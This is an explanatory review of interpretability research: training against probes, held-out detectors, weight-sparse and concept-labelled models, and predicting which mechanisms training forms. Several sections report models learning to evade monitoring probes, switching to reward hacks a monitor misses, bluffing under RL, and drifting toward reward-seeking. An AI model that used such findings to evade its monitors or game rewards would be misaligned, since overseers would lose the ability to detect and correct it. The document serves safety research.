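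In February 2026 Nanda said nobody knew whether developers could still fit a working probe to a model trained against a frozen one, how much harder it is to break a probe when no gradient flows through it, or whether such training would also break other tools, such as activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations in words). Nanda was most concerned about methods that retrain the probe at regular intervals, because they push the model to become hard to probe at all. The commenter who wanted a held-out detector worried more about how companies would behave in the meantime, and expected them to use any useful method until someone proved it did damage.

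*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that some methods reduce misbehaviour much faster than they reduce interpretability. Suppose a model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so a reward based on the probe mainly reinforces honesty. The post predicts much worse results when the gradient flows through the probe.

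This argument is strongest at the start of a run. Once training has removed the hacks the probe catches, most of the remaining hacks are ones it misses. The model that Ward and colleagues penalised did switch to a trick its monitor could not detect. The post also concedes that the reasoning probably fails against a superintelligence that is actively thinking about how to defeat the probe.

Steven Byrnes gives a more qualified defence in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, from February 2026. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but offers the human brain as an exception. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so a belief in the brain's learned model of the world can evidently trigger its reward system. Byrnes argues that this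 doesn't directly corrupt the belief, because rewards change what people want, while a separate process updates what they believe.

A language model has no such division. One commenter suggested creating it with gradient routing, so that rewards based on the model's internals would update only the parameters responsible for wants. But it is not clear that such parameters exist, or that a model built to have them would be competitive. A few days after publishing, Byrnes added a correction saying that, even in a brain-like system, the reward will still reinforce a deceptive plan that arises by chance and that the detector misses.

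### Holding a detector back

Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, proposes using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. The tools could be divided by how much compute they need. A training tool has to run throughout training, so it must use little compute, and McGrath suggests SAEs and similar decompositions. A thorough test happens once, before release, so it can use more compute, and developers could run activation oracles or AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

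The two sets of tools may not be as independent as they look. According to McGrath, the most successful tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that undermined it could disable several at once. McGrath therefore puts more trust in flexible tools such as activation oracles, and describes the plan as hypothetical until someone has tested it extensively. Nanda had responded similarly to the demand for a held-out detector, saying that nonlinear probes may still work if linear probes fail, and that activation oracles may work if all probes fail.

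*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) contains a small example of such a second check. It used a linear probe during training to detect whether a hint in the prompt had influenced a model's answer, then scored the results again with a behavioural measure to check that the improvement was not an artefact of the probe. The probe and the behavioural measure are not fully independent, because the probe had learned from labels based on how the hint changed the model's output probabilities.

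The Alignment Forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* describes a stricter condition. Developers could train on interpretability tools if they ran their evaluations on the model from before that training, trusted the new version no more than the old one, and made the old version just as widely available. The training then wouldn't affect the check, but most users might not be using the model being checked, and the check can't detect a fault that first appears in the later training.

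### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a detector "still works" depends on how much of it developers are allowed to replace. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels.

| Level | Detector | What it means if this detector works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | Developers can keep using the monitor they have |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still there in a simple form |
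| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The concept is still there, perhaps in a form that linear probes miss |
| 4 | A new probe at a different layer | The concept is readable somewhere in the model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The concept is visible from outside |

Level 2 is fairly easy to reach. Developers who have kept their labelled examples can run them through the trained model and fit a new probe to the activations. But they first have to realise that the old probe needs replacing, which its readings may not reveal. A detector at level 5 provides no evidence about what is readable inside the trained model. It is enough for a fault that appears in the text, such as a harmful answer, but not for a model that recognises a test without saying so.

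### Detectors after reinforcement learning

Fel and colleagues measured the first two levels in the number puzzle, in which the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file. They collected attempts by the untrained model and ran the same texts through every trained version. They scored how well the probe distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones using balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on the two kinds of action, so guessing scores 0.5.

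For harmfulness, they used 1,000 answers from a public dataset and scored the probes by AUROC. An AUROC of 0.87 means that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen safe one 87% of the time.

| Training signal | Original probe, without this training | Original probe afterwards | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, gradient through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
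| Number puzzle, score used only as a reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, gradient through the score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness, score used only as a reward | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | |

All the rewards in the number puzzle had stopped the cheating, so a developer could not have told from the models' behaviour that one of the probes had failed. When the gradient flowed through its score, the original probe went from 2 mistakes in 100 to 43, which is close to guessing. Without the gradient, it made 10 to 13. Fel and colleagues call a probe trained without the gradient "largely reliable", but it makes at least five times as many mistakes as before, and a developer who kept using it would want to measure its error rate again. In the harmfulness experiment, the probe lost much less accuracy when used as a reward, though it was a weaker detector to begin with.

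To confirm that the gradient was responsible, the researchers started with a loss computed on a frozen copy, which sent no gradient through the activations that the probe reads. They then added a loss that did send gradient through those activations. Adding it lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. This answers one of Nanda's questions, at least for models of this size, by showing that a probe keeps working much better when no gradient flows through it.

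When the gradient flowed through a probe at layer 19, the original probes at other layers also lost accuracy, from about layer 6 onwards, even though they had played no part in the training. A developer who had held one of them back as an independent test would have found it unreliable too, so a held-out detector apparently needs to differ from the training detector in more than its layer. New linear probes worked at all of these layers.

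The concept direction can move a long way without making the probe useless, so checking for movement can't replace measuring accuracy. In Mistral, training through the probe turned the difference of means for harmfulness by up to 62 degrees. Training with the reward from a frozen copy turned it by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still scored 0.84. This can happen because the difference of means need not match the probe's direction.

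Libon and colleagues concluded that training against probes does not have to take away developers' ability to monitor a model. They fitted new linear probes to their trained models and got AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 before training) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training). Fel and colleagues used the same harmfulness method and found that the original probe had failed. These results can both be right, because the information was still in the activations in a simple form (level 2), but the developers' existing detector no longer picked it up (level 1).

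A probe that is not part of the reward can still work after RL has made a model less honest. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models on logic puzzles with a reward that favored bluffing. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules, and it could earn a guaranteed reward by saying yes without a proof. In one set of runs where honesty collapsed, a linear probe they had fitted before the RL could still read the true answer from the activations.

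### Detectors after a reliance penalty

A reliance penalty does not require the model to stop representing a concept, so one might expect the detector to keep working. For sycophancy, it mostly did. After Fel and colleagues trained OLMo with the gradient-times-input penalty, the original direction's AUROC was 0.931, down from 0.981, and a refitted linear probe separated the two kinds of reply perfectly.

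However, that test was easy. It had only 96 pairs, with replies drawn from ten fixed templates. The model gives in in five of them and stands firm in the other five. The probe read the words before the answer letter, such as "I stand corrected", so it may have needed to recognise little more than the phrasing. A perfect score does not show that the probe would detect subtler flattery in an ordinary conversation.

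The bird classifiers gave more varied results. At the last layer, some penalties left the original background detector almost perfect, while the penalties that produced the most accurate classifiers reduced it to chance. A new nonlinear probe also failed there, which suggests that information about the background had largely disappeared from that layer. At a middle layer, all the penalties kept the original detector's AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0. After one of the deletion methods, the original detector scored only 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

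A penalised concept may therefore move to another direction, where a refitted linear probe will find it. It may instead become unreadable to linear probes at that layer, though a nonlinear probe there or a linear probe a little later in the network may still find it. Or it may vanish from the layer, in which case no probe there will work and developers have to look at other layers or at the output. Developers might welcome this if the concept is a photograph's background, which a bird classifier doesn't need, but it would be bad if the concept is harmfulness, which a chatbot needs to recognise. Fel and colleagues do not claim that this list of outcomes is complete.

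The experiments also bear on Nanda's worry about methods that keep retraining the probe. In a toy network, Fel and colleagues deleted the direction for a concept and kept recomputing that direction. When they recomputed it at least every 10 steps, linear probes could no longer read the concept, although the network still used it and a nonlinear probe could read it almost perfectly. The middle layer of the bird classifier showed the same pattern after the deletion method, but so far the language models have not. Libon and colleagues updated their probes after every training step, and the sycophancy penalty used a direction recomputed every 10 steps, yet new linear probes worked in both cases. In the harmfulness runs, a nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear probe's, and the difference was about the same in models trained without the penalty.

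### How far the measurements reach

The language models in the RL experiments had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The number-puzzle runs lasted 150 updates and used three random seeds, while the main harmfulness runs lasted 50 updates and used only one. Fel and colleagues say the results for frontier models and full-length training runs are still an open question.

The length of training clearly matters. When training Mistral through the probe continued for 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30. It then usually scored safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones, which is worse than having no detector. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. When a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward, the original probe performed much better, scoring 0.85 after 400 updates for Mistral and 0.86 after 1,000 for Llama, though by then the models' answers had deteriorated badly. McGrath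 likewise reports that the hallucination probe, which had scored text through a frozen copy, could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

Another weakness is that neither experiment tested the probes on text the trained model wrote. The number puzzle used attempts by the untrained model, and the harmfulness experiment used answers from an existing dataset. The results show that a trained model still represents cheating or harm when it processes text it didn't write, but not that a probe would catch any cheating the trained model might still do, which could look different from the untrained model's cheating.

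Refitting also requires reliable labels. It is easy to tell whether a model opened a file, and people can mostly agree on whether an answer is harmful. Labels are much harder to get for a model that hides its intentions, and the critics' main fear is that developers will lose the ability to detect such a model. The dishonesty probes of Libon and colleagues come closest to this case, but they were trained on examples in which researchers had instructed a model to deceive. Neither group tested activation oracles or long investigations by AI agents on its trained models, so Nanda's question about other tools is still open, and McGrath's division between training tools and testing tools has not been tried.

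## Building models whose parts have known functions

Developers have to refit probes after training because ordinary training does not fix where or how a network represents a concept. They could fix some of these representations beforehand by restricting the form of the network's components. One design keeps most of the weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and people can trace them. Another computes every prediction from a list of concepts named before training. Gradient routing also fixes a location in advance, but only for the material developers want to isolate.

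### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code with most weights held at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few connections makes it hard for a model to spread one concept over many channels.

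The procedure adds one step to the usual training loop. After each update, it keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and the limit is two. If an update produces 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02, the model continues with 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so one can become nonzero again if a later update makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight. Training starts without a limit, then introduces one and gradually lowers it.

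The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, which showed that the model depended on these parts.

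One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (mostly neurons and points where a module reads or writes a channel) and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

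Suppose the head's matching score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so the opening mark gets 148/(148 + 4) ≈ 97% of it. If the opening mark is a single mark, the second signal at that token might be −1. The head then passes on about −0.97, and the negative sign makes the model output a single mark.

The circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have traced these connections without knowing the task. But they explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. A circuit for counting brackets had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network once they included its less important parts.

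A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, which was not possible in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its ability and readability, but the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

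The researchers therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with bridges that translate activations between the two. In a preliminary test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest training a sparse model in this way for a narrow but important subject, such as deception. This would help diagnose ordinary models but would not prevent faults from forming in them.

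### A readable circuit that gives the wrong answer

The bracket circuit is easy to understand, but its method is wrong. The model must predict whether a Python list ends with one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model gets both right. But after 20 tokens the nested list also averages 0.1, and the model closes it with a single bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can also raise a flat list's average above the threshold, which makes the model close it with two brackets.

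Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so the sparse design did not introduce this fault. The design made the fault predictable, which is valuable, but training still produced a model that averaged the brackets when it should have counted them. Developers who use this design set how many connections a model may have, but not what those connections compute.

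Sparsity can even favour the wrong mechanism. In the toy X-ray classifier, whose score is a × lung + b × drain, each update raises b three times as much as a. If only one weight may be nonzero, the procedure always keeps b and sets a to zero. The resulting classifier is easy to understand, but it detects only the drain.

### Passing predictions through named concepts

Guide Labs, which sells models of this kind, gives developers more control over what the parts mean. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked tokens a block at a time. Just before the output layer, a concept module rewrites the model's activations as a sum of concepts.

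The researchers had to name the concepts before training. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the researchers grouped the tags into a library of 33,732 labels. They then trained a smaller model to apply these labels to the whole training set, about 11 billion passages. In a check on 34 concepts, people rated how well the labels fitted words typical of each concept. The library's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels that other people had written.

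If h is the activation vector that reaches the module, the module divides it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ is Σ kᵢKᵢ, where kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 for how active labelled concept i is, and Kᵢ is that concept's direction. The unknown part û has the same form, but its roughly 100,000 concepts have no labels and training decides what they represent. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score for a possible token y is also a sum of three parts, where W_y is the output layer's weights for that token:

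score(y) = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

For example, if the parts contribute 3, 2 and −1, the token scores 4. Developers can break down the 3 into the contributions of individual labelled concepts.

Training adds three terms to the usual language-modelling loss:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

- L_concept penalises the known part for missing a passage's labels or detecting concepts that the passage lacks. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model gets credit for detecting the concept at any token. If its probabilities at three tokens are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64.
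- L_rec trains the unknown part to reproduce whatever the correct labelled concepts would leave out of h, which keeps the residual small.
- L_indep penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they do not carry the same information twice.

The known part is unreliable early in training, so the output layer first receives the correct labels and later a mixture of these and the model's own predictions. This also discourages leakage, in which a concept's activation carries information beyond what its label describes. Madsen and colleagues' example is a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's measured effect on the output would be accurate, but a reader would misunderstand the cause.

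### How much of the model has a label

The three parts always add up to h, even if the concepts explain nothing, because the residual makes up any difference. Madsen and colleagues therefore randomly drop parts of the residual during training and measure how much of the output scores comes from the concepts. They add up the absolute sizes of the contributions, so the example above gives (3 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 1) ≈ 0.83.

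For Steerling-8B the figure is 0.876, which leaves about 12% to the residual. The figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so less than 88% of each prediction has a human-readable explanation. In the example, the labelled concepts account for only half. The researchers also tried removing the residual, which would bring the figure to 1.0 automatically, but the model lost too much ability.

The module contains about 4% of the parameters. The other 96% form a transformer that determines which concepts are active, and the design does not label anything inside it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this property, which they call inherent interpretability, "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". A developer can see that a concept contributed to an answer, but needs the usual tools to find out why the concept was active.

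### Results at larger scale

To test whether models stay readable as they grow, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computation. They used these models to predict Steerling-8B's results, once from total computation and once from model size and amount of data as separate variables.

| Measure | Improves mainly with | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
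|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | Size | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown parts (lower is better) | Size | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of output scores from concepts | Both | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts' directions and labels, out of 5 | Data | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger model has more room to keep concepts apart, while more data clarifies what each concept means. It describes the overlap result as better than predicted, which is true only of the prediction from computation alone. The overlap was much worse than predicted from model size and data, even though that method had fitted the smaller models better.

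The loss in ability is harder to judge. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ from Steerling-8B in data and architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the concept module's effect.

The smaller models offer a fairer test because the researchers trained them with and without the module. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. But the concept library is the same size in every model, and in a 10-million-parameter model the module takes up about 89% of the parameters. The smallest concept models therefore do unusually badly, which makes concept models seem to improve faster with scale than they really do. The fitted curves show concept models overtaking ordinary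 ones if extended far enough, probably because of this distortion.

### Suppressing a concept by name

To suppress a concept in an ordinary model, developers first have to estimate its direction. In Steerling-8B, the direction is one of the model's parameters. Developers subtract it from the activations in later layers and lower the scores of the tokens it promotes. Madsen and colleagues cancel only the concept's positive effects on the scores, because cancelling the negative ones would make some tokens more likely in unrelated texts. For example, if a publishing concept adds 2 to the score for "journal" and −1 to the score for "problem", cancelling both would raise the score for "problem".

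Building a direction into the model did not guarantee that steering with it would work. Steering was unreliable on a late pretraining checkpoint, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any steering during training. The overlap between known and unknown concepts had also risen sharply in the last third of the run.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B, before any safety training, gave harmful answers to 80% of prompts about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. Intervening on the model's concepts reduced this to 29%, a lower rate than that of a Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

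One intervention replaced the model's concept activations with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". This can turn almost any answer into a refusal, so someone still has to decide which prompts to apply it to. Guide Labs says it focused on safety and has only begun to test how reliable the method is.

The 80% also shows that the labels did not prevent the harmful behaviour from forming. The model learned it from its training data, as an ordinary model would, and the concept module only gave developers a convenient place to repair it. Of the library's 33,732 labels, about 33,600 describe the content of texts and only eight concern alignment. Developers could add more alignment labels, but only for behaviour they can describe and an automatic labeller can recognise in a short passage.

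### What a label cannot guarantee

Suppose the hospital's engineers build a classifier with two labelled concepts, "drain" and "collapsed lung". They can now see how much each concept contributes to a decision, which is an improvement. But relying on the drain still gives a low loss, so training doesn't discourage it.

If the engineers leave "drain" out of the library, L_rec trains the unknown part to represent whatever the labelled concepts miss, so the drain may end up there unlabelled. If they keep the label but prevent the output layer from using it, the classifier may still use the drain earlier, when it decides whether the "collapsed lung" concept is active. In the toy archive every collapsed lung comes with a drain, so a drain detector would match the "collapsed lung" labels perfectly. The diagnosis would then seem to depend entirely on the lung.

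Labels that separate the two would prevent this, but they require X-rays of untreated patients with collapsed lungs. Those X-rays would have helped an ordinary classifier too.

A labelled library may be more useful for applying a diagnosis from one model to the next. In an ordinary network, the component that detects drains may be in a different place after each training run. Guide Labs points out that its concept vocabulary stays the same across runs and model sizes, so developers who find a fault in one model know which concept to check in its successor. They would still have to confirm that the concept detects the same thing in both models.

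### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

Both designs would be less necessary if ordinary training already produced interpretable parts. Cammarata estimates that most neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, which suggests that it often does. Cammarata also re-examined InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn also made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

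Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that branch out into related concepts as they learn. For example, one neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions using different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

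One neuron reported in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The texts that activate it seem unrelated, but its effect is the same each time. Knowing that effect is not enough to determine whether "John" is the right answer to a given question.

How much of a network people would have to read is also in dispute. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks called experts, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000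 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if each of those neurons has a clear description, a complete account of a single prediction would be very long.

Readable neurons also leave the connections between them unexplained. A neuron in a dense model can have thousands of connections, and the follow-up to the sparse models found that single weights in dense models are mostly hard to explain. Sparse models therefore still have an advantage for tracing a whole computation. For many practical purposes, though, neurons in dense models may be enough. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that such neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

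testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responds to Goodfire's results by going back to the original reasons for studying networks from the inside, which included anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone has seen it. A neuron's description may be accurate on ordinary text and still not reveal how the neuron will combine with others on an unusual input. Gao and colleagues did anticipate errors of this kind in the bracket circuit, but only after working out how its parts fit together.

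## Predicting which mechanisms a training run will form

Suppose the hospital's engineers know exactly how their X-ray classifier detects chest drains. To stop the next classifier from developing the same detector, they also need to know which training conditions produced it. The cause could be the mix of images, their order, the network's random initial weights, or the length of the run. The engineers can't tell which by examining the finished classifier. They have to watch the mechanism form during training, or change one condition at a time and see which mechanism they get.

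### Following a circuit through training

To watch a mechanism form, researchers save copies of the model during training (checkpoints) and run the same measurements on each one. A much-studied example is the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". It needs attention heads in two layers:

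1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The activations at "cat" then record that the previous token was "the".
2. At the second "the", a head in a later layer looks for a position whose previous token was "the". It finds "cat" and makes the model more likely to write it again.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tracked this circuit in a small language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads, and no MLPs. One score measured how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier appearance ("cat" in the example), and another measured how strongly it attends to the token just before the current one. When both scores rise during training, the circuit is forming. Models with the same design and data usually formed one induction head but sometimes formed two, so the function was more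 predictable than the number of heads that carried it out.

Checkpoints show when a mechanism appears and what appears alongside it. To find out what causes it, researchers have to change the training.

### Calculating which data produce a structure

Wang and Murfet, who work at the research organisation Timaeus, call their method "patterning" and describe it as the reverse of interpretability. They start with the internal structure they want and calculate which training data would produce it. The method assumes that small changes in the data cause proportional changes inside the model:

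dμ = χ dh

Here h lists the weight of each kind of text in the training data, and μ lists measurements of the model's internals. In the language model, each attention head has one measurement, the average rise in loss when only that head's weights vary around their trained values. Each entry of the matrix χ is a susceptibility, the rate at which one measurement changes as one kind of text gains weight.

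Researchers can estimate χ without retraining the model. They move its weights around at random, staying mostly where the loss is low, and compute

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the measurement for a head, ℓ is the loss on a particular token, and L is the average loss. If φ and ℓ tend to rise together, χ is negative. Giving that token more weight would favour settings where its loss is low, and φ is low there too.

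To choose the data, they invert the relation:

dh = χ† dμ_target

χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired change inside the model, if any change can. Suppose adding one unit of text A raises two measurements by 2 and 1, while adding one unit of text B raises both by 1. To raise only the first measurement, developers would add one unit of A and remove one unit of B. The first measurement then rises by 2 − 1 = 1, and the second changes by 1 − 1 = 0. If every kind of text moved both measurements equally, no mixture could move only one of them.

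For the induction circuit, the calculation identified the tokens that complete a repeated sequence. Wang and Murfet retrained the model with the loss on the strongest of these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random seeds for each setting. A multiplier of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Multipliers of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and more strongly, and models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads. Removing the repeated sequences also changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

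The prevention result is not very surprising, since anyone who knew what an induction circuit does could have guessed that it would not form if the loss ignored repeated sequences. It is harder to predict which mechanism will form when the data fit a good one and a bad one equally well, as in the X-ray archive.

### Choosing between two rules that fit the same data

Wang and Murfet's other experiment has this problem. Small transformers learn to judge whether a sequence of parentheses is properly nested, as (()) is and )) is not. The training data leave out sequences like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses. Testing the model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because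 a model that only counts accepts them.

To predict which rule training will favour, Wang and Murfet use a quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ. It measures how precisely the weights must be set for a rule to work. Each time the permitted excess loss halves, the volume of suitable weight settings shrinks by a factor of about 2^λ. For two rules A and B that fit n examples equally well, Bayesian statistics gives, approximately,

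ln(odds of A over B) = (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

so the rule with the lower λ is favoured. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are 10,000^0.5 = 100 to 1. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, though, and Wang and Murfet treat the idea that it prefers the same solutions as a hypothesis.

They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for examples that would raise λ for one rule much more than for the other. They found two types. "Almost nested" examples are correct sequences with two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as (()))). "Almost equal" examples have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but at most points, reading from left to right, there have been more closing than opening ones, as in ))(()). Both rules reject both types, so adding them doesn't directly show the model which rule to use.

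The researchers then trained 100 models on each version of the data. On the original data, most models learned to count and some learned to check the nesting. Average accuracy across the models on the omitted sequences was 31.0%. With more almost-nested examples, all 100 learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. With more almost-equal examples, more models learned to check the nesting, and accuracy rose to 49.7%.

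For X-rays, this would let engineers favour the lung detector using only images where the lung and the drain point to the same diagnosis. The other methods needed images where they differ, or a direction computed from such images. But the experiment was much better at producing the wrong rule than the right one. The almost-equal examples also worked for an unexpected reason. They were supposed to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes small changes.

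The method also needed trained models that already used each rule. If all of a hospital's classifiers detected drains, it would have no lung-based classifier to measure. Estimating susceptibilities also takes so much computation that larger models will need more efficient methods. Bhalla and colleagues' forecasts for preference data worked on models of practical size, but they predicted what a model would write, not which rule it would use.

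### Why traits spread in reinforcement learning

RL has no fixed dataset to reweight beforehand, but developers can try to predict which of the model's existing behaviours the reward will make more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to predict a behaviour's spread from how common it is after SFT and how much the reward favours it.

In GRPO, each answer raises its own probability in proportion to its advantage, which is how far its reward lies above its group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If a behaviour appears in a share π of answers and has an average advantage Ā, its share changes in each batch by roughly

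Δπ = κη Ā π

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. Suppose κη is 0.1. A common behaviour appears in 20% of answers with an advantage of 0.1, and a rare one in 1% with an advantage of 1. The common behaviour grows by 1% per batch and the rare one by 10%. If the advantages stayed the same, the rare behaviour would reach 31% after 36 batches and overtake the common one, at 29%. In practice an advantage shrinks as a behaviour takes over, because most of the group then has it. A test of the model after SFT could easily miss something that appears in 1% of answers, or dismiss it as unimportant.

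By the same reasoning, the average reward should rise at a rate of κησ, where σ is the spread of rewards within a group. The Beam researchers fitted κη on a single run and used it to predict the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. Their predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, higher than predictions based only on the best result the model could reach in several attempts. Such forecasts can help developers compare reward functions before an expensive run.

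Early checkpoints also help with prediction. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most important part of the weight change in RL grows at a steady rate along one direction. In the paper's 2026 version, which covers 13 models and 10 algorithms, extrapolating from a short early period made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. This extrapolation predicts how well the model will reason, but it could miss a hack that starts halfway through a run.

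Neither forecast explains why the model behaves as it does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several theories of what RL produces: a model that pursues reward for its own sake, a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, or a model with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these could produce highly rewarded behaviour, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one forms.

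*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that RL on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its simplified mathematical model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more varied the tasks have to be for it to dominate.

A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed in an environment either with a trick that works only there or with a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. The trick starts out 100 times as common, and each approach grows by 6% in every batch that rewards it. After 100 batches in one environment, the trick is still 100 times as common. If the 100 batches are instead split equally among ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick grows in only 10 batches, from 100 to 179 on a relative scale. The general strategy grows in all 100, from 1 to 339, and ends up almost twice as common as any one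 trick.

The calculation assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the others. Under the same assumption, training on a variety of environments would also favour good general strategies, such as doing what the user asked. Seeking reward would be favoured over them only where it earns more reward, for instance because some graders can be fooled.

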